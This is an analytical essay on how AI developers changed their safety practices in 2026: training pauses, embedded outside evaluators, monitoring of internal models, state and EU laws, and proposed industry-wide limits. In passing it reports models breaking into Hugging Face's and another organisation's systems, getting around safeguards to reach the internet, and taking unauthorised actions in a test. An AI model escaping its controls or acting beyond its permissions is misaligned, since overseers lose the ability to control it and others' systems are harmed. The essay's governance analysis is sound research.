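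When Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026, no other frontier developer published a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed that also covered internal models. Since then, OpenAI has revised its safety practices but has not announced an equivalent of the Risk Report.

OpenAI's revision is the best available test of the fear that others would loosen their terms. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI said it would extend its Preparedness Framework. All the changes it described were stricter. It had slowed some training, isolated risky experiments from the internet, and begun to monitor all training and testing in which its more capable models use tools. It estimated that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. It also now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended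 throughout training.

OpenAI did not attribute any of this to Anthropic's example. It gave two other reasons. During testing, one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and early evidence suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated it. As with ground-warning systems in aircraft, an accident seems to have changed the company's practice more in a few weeks than a competitor's example had in years.

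The revision came late by OpenAI's own standard. In April 2025 the company wrote that it expected to update the framework before it had a critical model, but it was still using the existing framework when *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated Astra critical for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI says the team still exists.

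The record since February 2026 does not yet show OpenAI following Anthropic's retreat or copying its new reports. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that all developers would share. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in February, when it decided that some safeguards make sense only if everyone adopts them.

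### Frameworks become law

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. Developers can show compliance by signing a code of practice, which obliges them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria.

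All three laws build on what companies had already done, and Williams and Freund describe the voluntary frameworks as a foundation for them. At least one leading firm, Anthropic, supported California's bill before it passed, whereas the FCC adopted AT&T's technical limits on telephone equipment over the company's objections.

The laws apply even to companies that did not follow other firms' example or keep their own promises. Mistral, which had not published the framework it promised at Seoul, signed the European code. Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act still applies to it.

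Regulation has also restored some protections that companies had removed. In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework and moved nuclear and radiological dangers to a lower category. The European code requires signatories to cover harmful manipulation as well as nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI includes them all in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy the California and European rules. The gain may be modest, because OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Still, the change is hard to explain by imitation, because OpenAI made it in the document meant for regulators.

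California's law is weaker on what a framework must promise. A developer that changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, which addresses the complaint about unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, but the new version can promise less. Anthropic published version 3.0 of its framework almost two months after the law took effect, with a long public explanation. The law therefore makes it hard for a company to withdraw its framework quietly but does not require any particular level of safeguards.

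The fines may encourage vagueness, since a company is more likely to violate a precise promise than a loose one. Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to cover its legal duties, and OpenAI has published a governance framework for the same purpose. Both companies have kept their original frameworks for commitments that go beyond the law, and OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. But if courts and regulators look only at the compliance documents, the companies' more ambitious promises will remain voluntary, as they were in 2023.

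## Training pauses and embedded evaluators at AI companies

Publishing a safety framework requires little more of a company than writing it. Halting a training run is expensive because it leaves computers idle and gives competitors time to catch up. Letting outsiders watch the work is risky because they may publish something embarrassing. AI companies did some of both in 2026, which makes that year a harder test of the race to the top than the spread of frameworks.

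### Four slowdowns

OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed the training of new models twice in 2026, and gave safety as the reason.

| Company and date | Length | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Astra seemed to reach the critical level for cyberattacks |
| Anthropic, disclosed around 1 September | Several weeks | Two incidents reported in late July |
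| OpenAI, September | 11 days | An internal model gained unauthorised internet access |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | From November until at least January | No incident |

Training has two main stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks and receives a score for the results. During the August pause, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested smaller ones. It reported great cost and delays to its research. Its staff must now halt an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false.

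One reason OpenAI slowed work on Astra was that its own framework required it to do so until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had never paused any development over safety, and the company told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically".

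That requirement goes back to OpenAI's first framework, which was probably influenced by Anthropic's. If so, OpenAI kept the promise even though Anthropic, which had made it first, dropped it in February 2026. This supports the idea of a race to the top in one respect, because an example from 2023 may have helped to produce a real sacrifice three years later.

OpenAI's announcement of a training pause on 18 August may have prompted Anthropic to disclose its own first pause, but it probably did not prompt the pause itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic disclosed its pause about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. Anthropic attributed the pause to two earlier incidents, including one in which its Claude Mythos 5 model took unauthorised actions during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI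 blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Anthropic's pause had lasted several weeks by the start of September, so the company had probably already stopped some training when it took that position.

OpenAI's September pause followed another security failure, in which Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that a model got around safeguards to reach the internet. Lotz also reports that Amodei described Anthropic's November delay as proactive, not a response to an incident or a credible concern about one. The November delay is therefore the best test of leading by example, since in Hermalin's model a leader convinces followers by making a sacrifice that nobody forced. OpenAI published a proposal for shared limits later the same day,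 but Lotz reports no matching delay. It is too early to expect one, since a company that decided in December to postpone a training run might not say so for weeks.

Amodei also announced a trial rule under which Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. He calls this a small first step towards preventing full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

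A made-up example shows how much the rule slows research. Suppose a company has a new model every 90 days, and each one lets its researchers work 20 percent faster than the last. Without the wait, they would do as much in those 90 days as in 108 days with the old model. The wait reduces that to 105 days' worth, a loss of about 3 percent. If each new model doubled their speed, the loss would be about 8 percent. The loss is small now but grows as AI takes over more of the research, which is also when a company would be most tempted to abandon the rule.

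### Who did not slow down

When Nolan wrote on 2 September, Anthropic was only the second leading developer to reveal such a pause. Neither Google, Meta, xAI nor any Chinese developer is known to have announced that it slowed training for safety reasons. A late model from one of them would not prove that it had, because disappointing test results or a shortage of computing power can also cause delays.

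According to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Congressman Lieu's office, Meta disclosed in early August that a model it was developing had hacked another organisation's system after an outside testing company set up a test wrongly. Meta therefore had an incident of its own and, within a month, the example of two rivals that had paused, but it has not announced a pause. It may have considered its incident less serious because it blamed the testing company, but this rough comparison with its rivals suggests that neither an incident nor an example is enough by itself to make a company pause.

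Staff put pressure on several companies at once. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a mechanism that could slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours, and that some people in the industry saw the pauses as its direct result. Amodei's race to the top also relies on staff to influence companies, but here employees of four companies made the same demand together. The signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so the pressure did not come only from junior staff.

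Rivals found it easier to agree with the leader than to follow its example. Karpf notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both responded favourably to Amodei's September call to slow down. Musk's support has not led to any known pause at xAI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions by each company.

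### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside an AI company with access like an employee's. In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving a team of evaluators this access. The team would check whether the company kept its safety promises, report incidents, and assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He took the idea from banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors inside a bank.

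Outside assessment of internal models began before September. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought (the text in which they work through a problem). In September, Anthropic promised much deeper and continuing access.

Altman made a similar pledge on 12 September, the weekend Amodei's essay appeared. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes it as a response to Anthropic's. Altman promised "employee-like access", the phrase Amodei had used. The shared use of such an unusual phrase is evidence of imitation, in the same way as the 398-day limit on certificates. OpenAI was also under pressure after the Hugging Face breach, which made a promise of outside scrutiny more attractive. Even so,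 this is the clearest case of quick imitation among the leading AI companies in 2026.

OpenAI delivered something more limited. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations. Details of their work come from Mowshowitz, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

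| Assessor | What it examines | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models, to help monitor and debug training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run |
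| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December, without pay |

Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on each request for more access. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board-level body, will receive the full findings. OpenAI can ask both Transluce and Apollo to remove confidential information from their reports.

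OpenAI also restricts assessors' conversations with its staff. Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before a substantive discussion with any employee who is not on an approved list. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it in another way. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, says in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

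The agreements make the gap easier to measure because Apollo and Transluce can both say publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the requests that OpenAI refused. In the two-firm example, a follower improves only if outsiders can see how far it lags. Published refusals make a lag visible, but there are no refusals to publish for a company that never invited assessors.

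OpenAI has also tried to shape the practice it adopted. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 22 September the company published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One of the principles would give companies time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Anthropic may have started this round of imitation, but OpenAI's terms could still become the standard. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with its own embedded evaluators.

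### The White House accord

At the end of September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on what they called "super intelligence". According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine reports in *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* that Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia joined the White House meeting, and that the administration was considering whether to make the commitments binding. In his November essay, Amodei writes that the accord "advocated similar steps" to Anthropic's embedded evaluators across the industry.

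The accord came about two weeks after Amodei's essay, but some agreement on outside testing was likely even without the essay. Semafor reported that Trump had signed an order in June requiring a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August. Members of Congress were also working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by early August. The essay may still have affected what the accord contained.

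The accord also gave OpenAI an easier promise to keep. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presented its November pilot as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. He welcomes the pilot because it was voluntary, but considers it a retreat from employee-like access. A voluntary agreement can therefore spread a weak version of a practice to companies that would not have copied the leader, while letting a company that had promised more do less. The 2016 pledge on automatic braking had a similar drawback, because NHTSA used it as a reason to refuse a stricter rule.

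### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable superintelligence should become relative to people. Under their plan, developers would agree on the limits and put safeguards in place before each step up in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

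Amodei's second essay had appeared earlier that day, but OpenAI was not simply answering it. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Pachocki had proposed limits for the whole industry a week before. Amodei's September essay had in turn asked companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The two companies have been borrowing from each other, and their leaders signed the same letter in the summer.

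Amodei proposes limits on how fast AI advances, together with legal requirements for risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, while OpenAI proposes limits on how intelligent AI becomes. A speed limit doesn't require agreement on how intelligent is too intelligent, but it only delays AI reaching a dangerous level. A limit on intelligence addresses that danger directly, provided developers can measure how intelligent their systems are.

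Pachocki suggested perplexity as the shared measure. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. If a model gives the two words of a text probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the geometric mean is 1/4, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 4. A model that gave both words a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

Perplexity is a single number that is hard to dispute once everyone uses the same text. But a model that has seen the text in training will score too well, so someone would have to keep the text secret. Perplexity also mostly reflects pre-training. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research with little change in how well it predicts ordinary text. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning in August, and a limit on perplexity alone might have allowed the training that OpenAI thought it had to stop.

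### Would a joint slowdown entrench the leaders?

*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports critics' view that a slowdown among the largest developers could consolidate those companies' power just as many others are trying to catch up. Karpf thinks that all Amodei's proposals would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise any that got in its way. Amodei gives the critics some support when he writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Investors would find that reassuring, but an outsider could read it as a promise that the current leaders will keep their lead.

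The effect depends on which companies the limits bind. If they apply only to the most capable models, smaller companies can narrow the gap while the leaders wait. That creates a different risk, because in the racing model a leader with a close rival cuts back on safety. If every developer has to pay for embedded evaluators and constant monitoring, the burden falls hardest on small companies, as in Salop and Scheffman's model of raising rivals' costs. The remedy is to apply these requirements only above a capability threshold, though the leaders should not choose that threshold.

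### Can companies police themselves?

Karpf objects that embedded evaluators copy the visible part of bank supervision without the legal power behind it. Supervisors can sit inside banks because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines, whereas a company can send away an evaluator it invited. Karpf also asks who will pay the evaluators. He argues that those who earn a fraction of what the company's employees earn will eventually apply for jobs there, and those on the same salaries will depend on the company's money. He compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen.

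OpenAI's terms with Transluce address part of Karpf's concern. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. The Goodfire agreement is closer to what Karpf fears. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, and he cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused.

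Amodei also wants governments to make such access compulsory. Until they do, evaluators can still inform people who have legal power. NPR reports that a recent assessment of how far Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own research led to calls for new regulation. That is an achievement for assessors with no power to give orders, but it depended on Anthropic letting them in. The studies of chemical plants, where audits without legal force had no measurable effect, suggest that evaluations may achieve little if companies keep control of access.

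### Antitrust law

Competitors who agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, and a joint slowdown might count as such an agreement. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

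The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they apply to different activities. A company needs no waiver to pause its own training, publish a safety technique or let in evaluators. Two rivals that agreed on how fast to train their next models would face much greater legal risk, and Amodei had written that some useful forms of coordination "will require government support". The race to the top has a legal advantage because a company that copies a rival without an agreement is normally within the law. The lawsuit tests how far that protection goes when chief executives publicly endorse each other's calls to slow down.

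For *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust specialists about a special exemption. Most opposed a formal one but welcomed guidance from regulators. The government's 1969 case against the carmakers is a reason for caution, because the companies had allegedly used their cooperation on pollution controls to delay them. The subscribers instead accuse the AI companies of delaying the product itself. An exemption would have to allow agreements to add precautions but not agreements to delay them, and outsiders may find the two hard to tell apart when the talks are private. A law that set the pace for every developer would avoid this problem, because the companies would not have to agree with each other.
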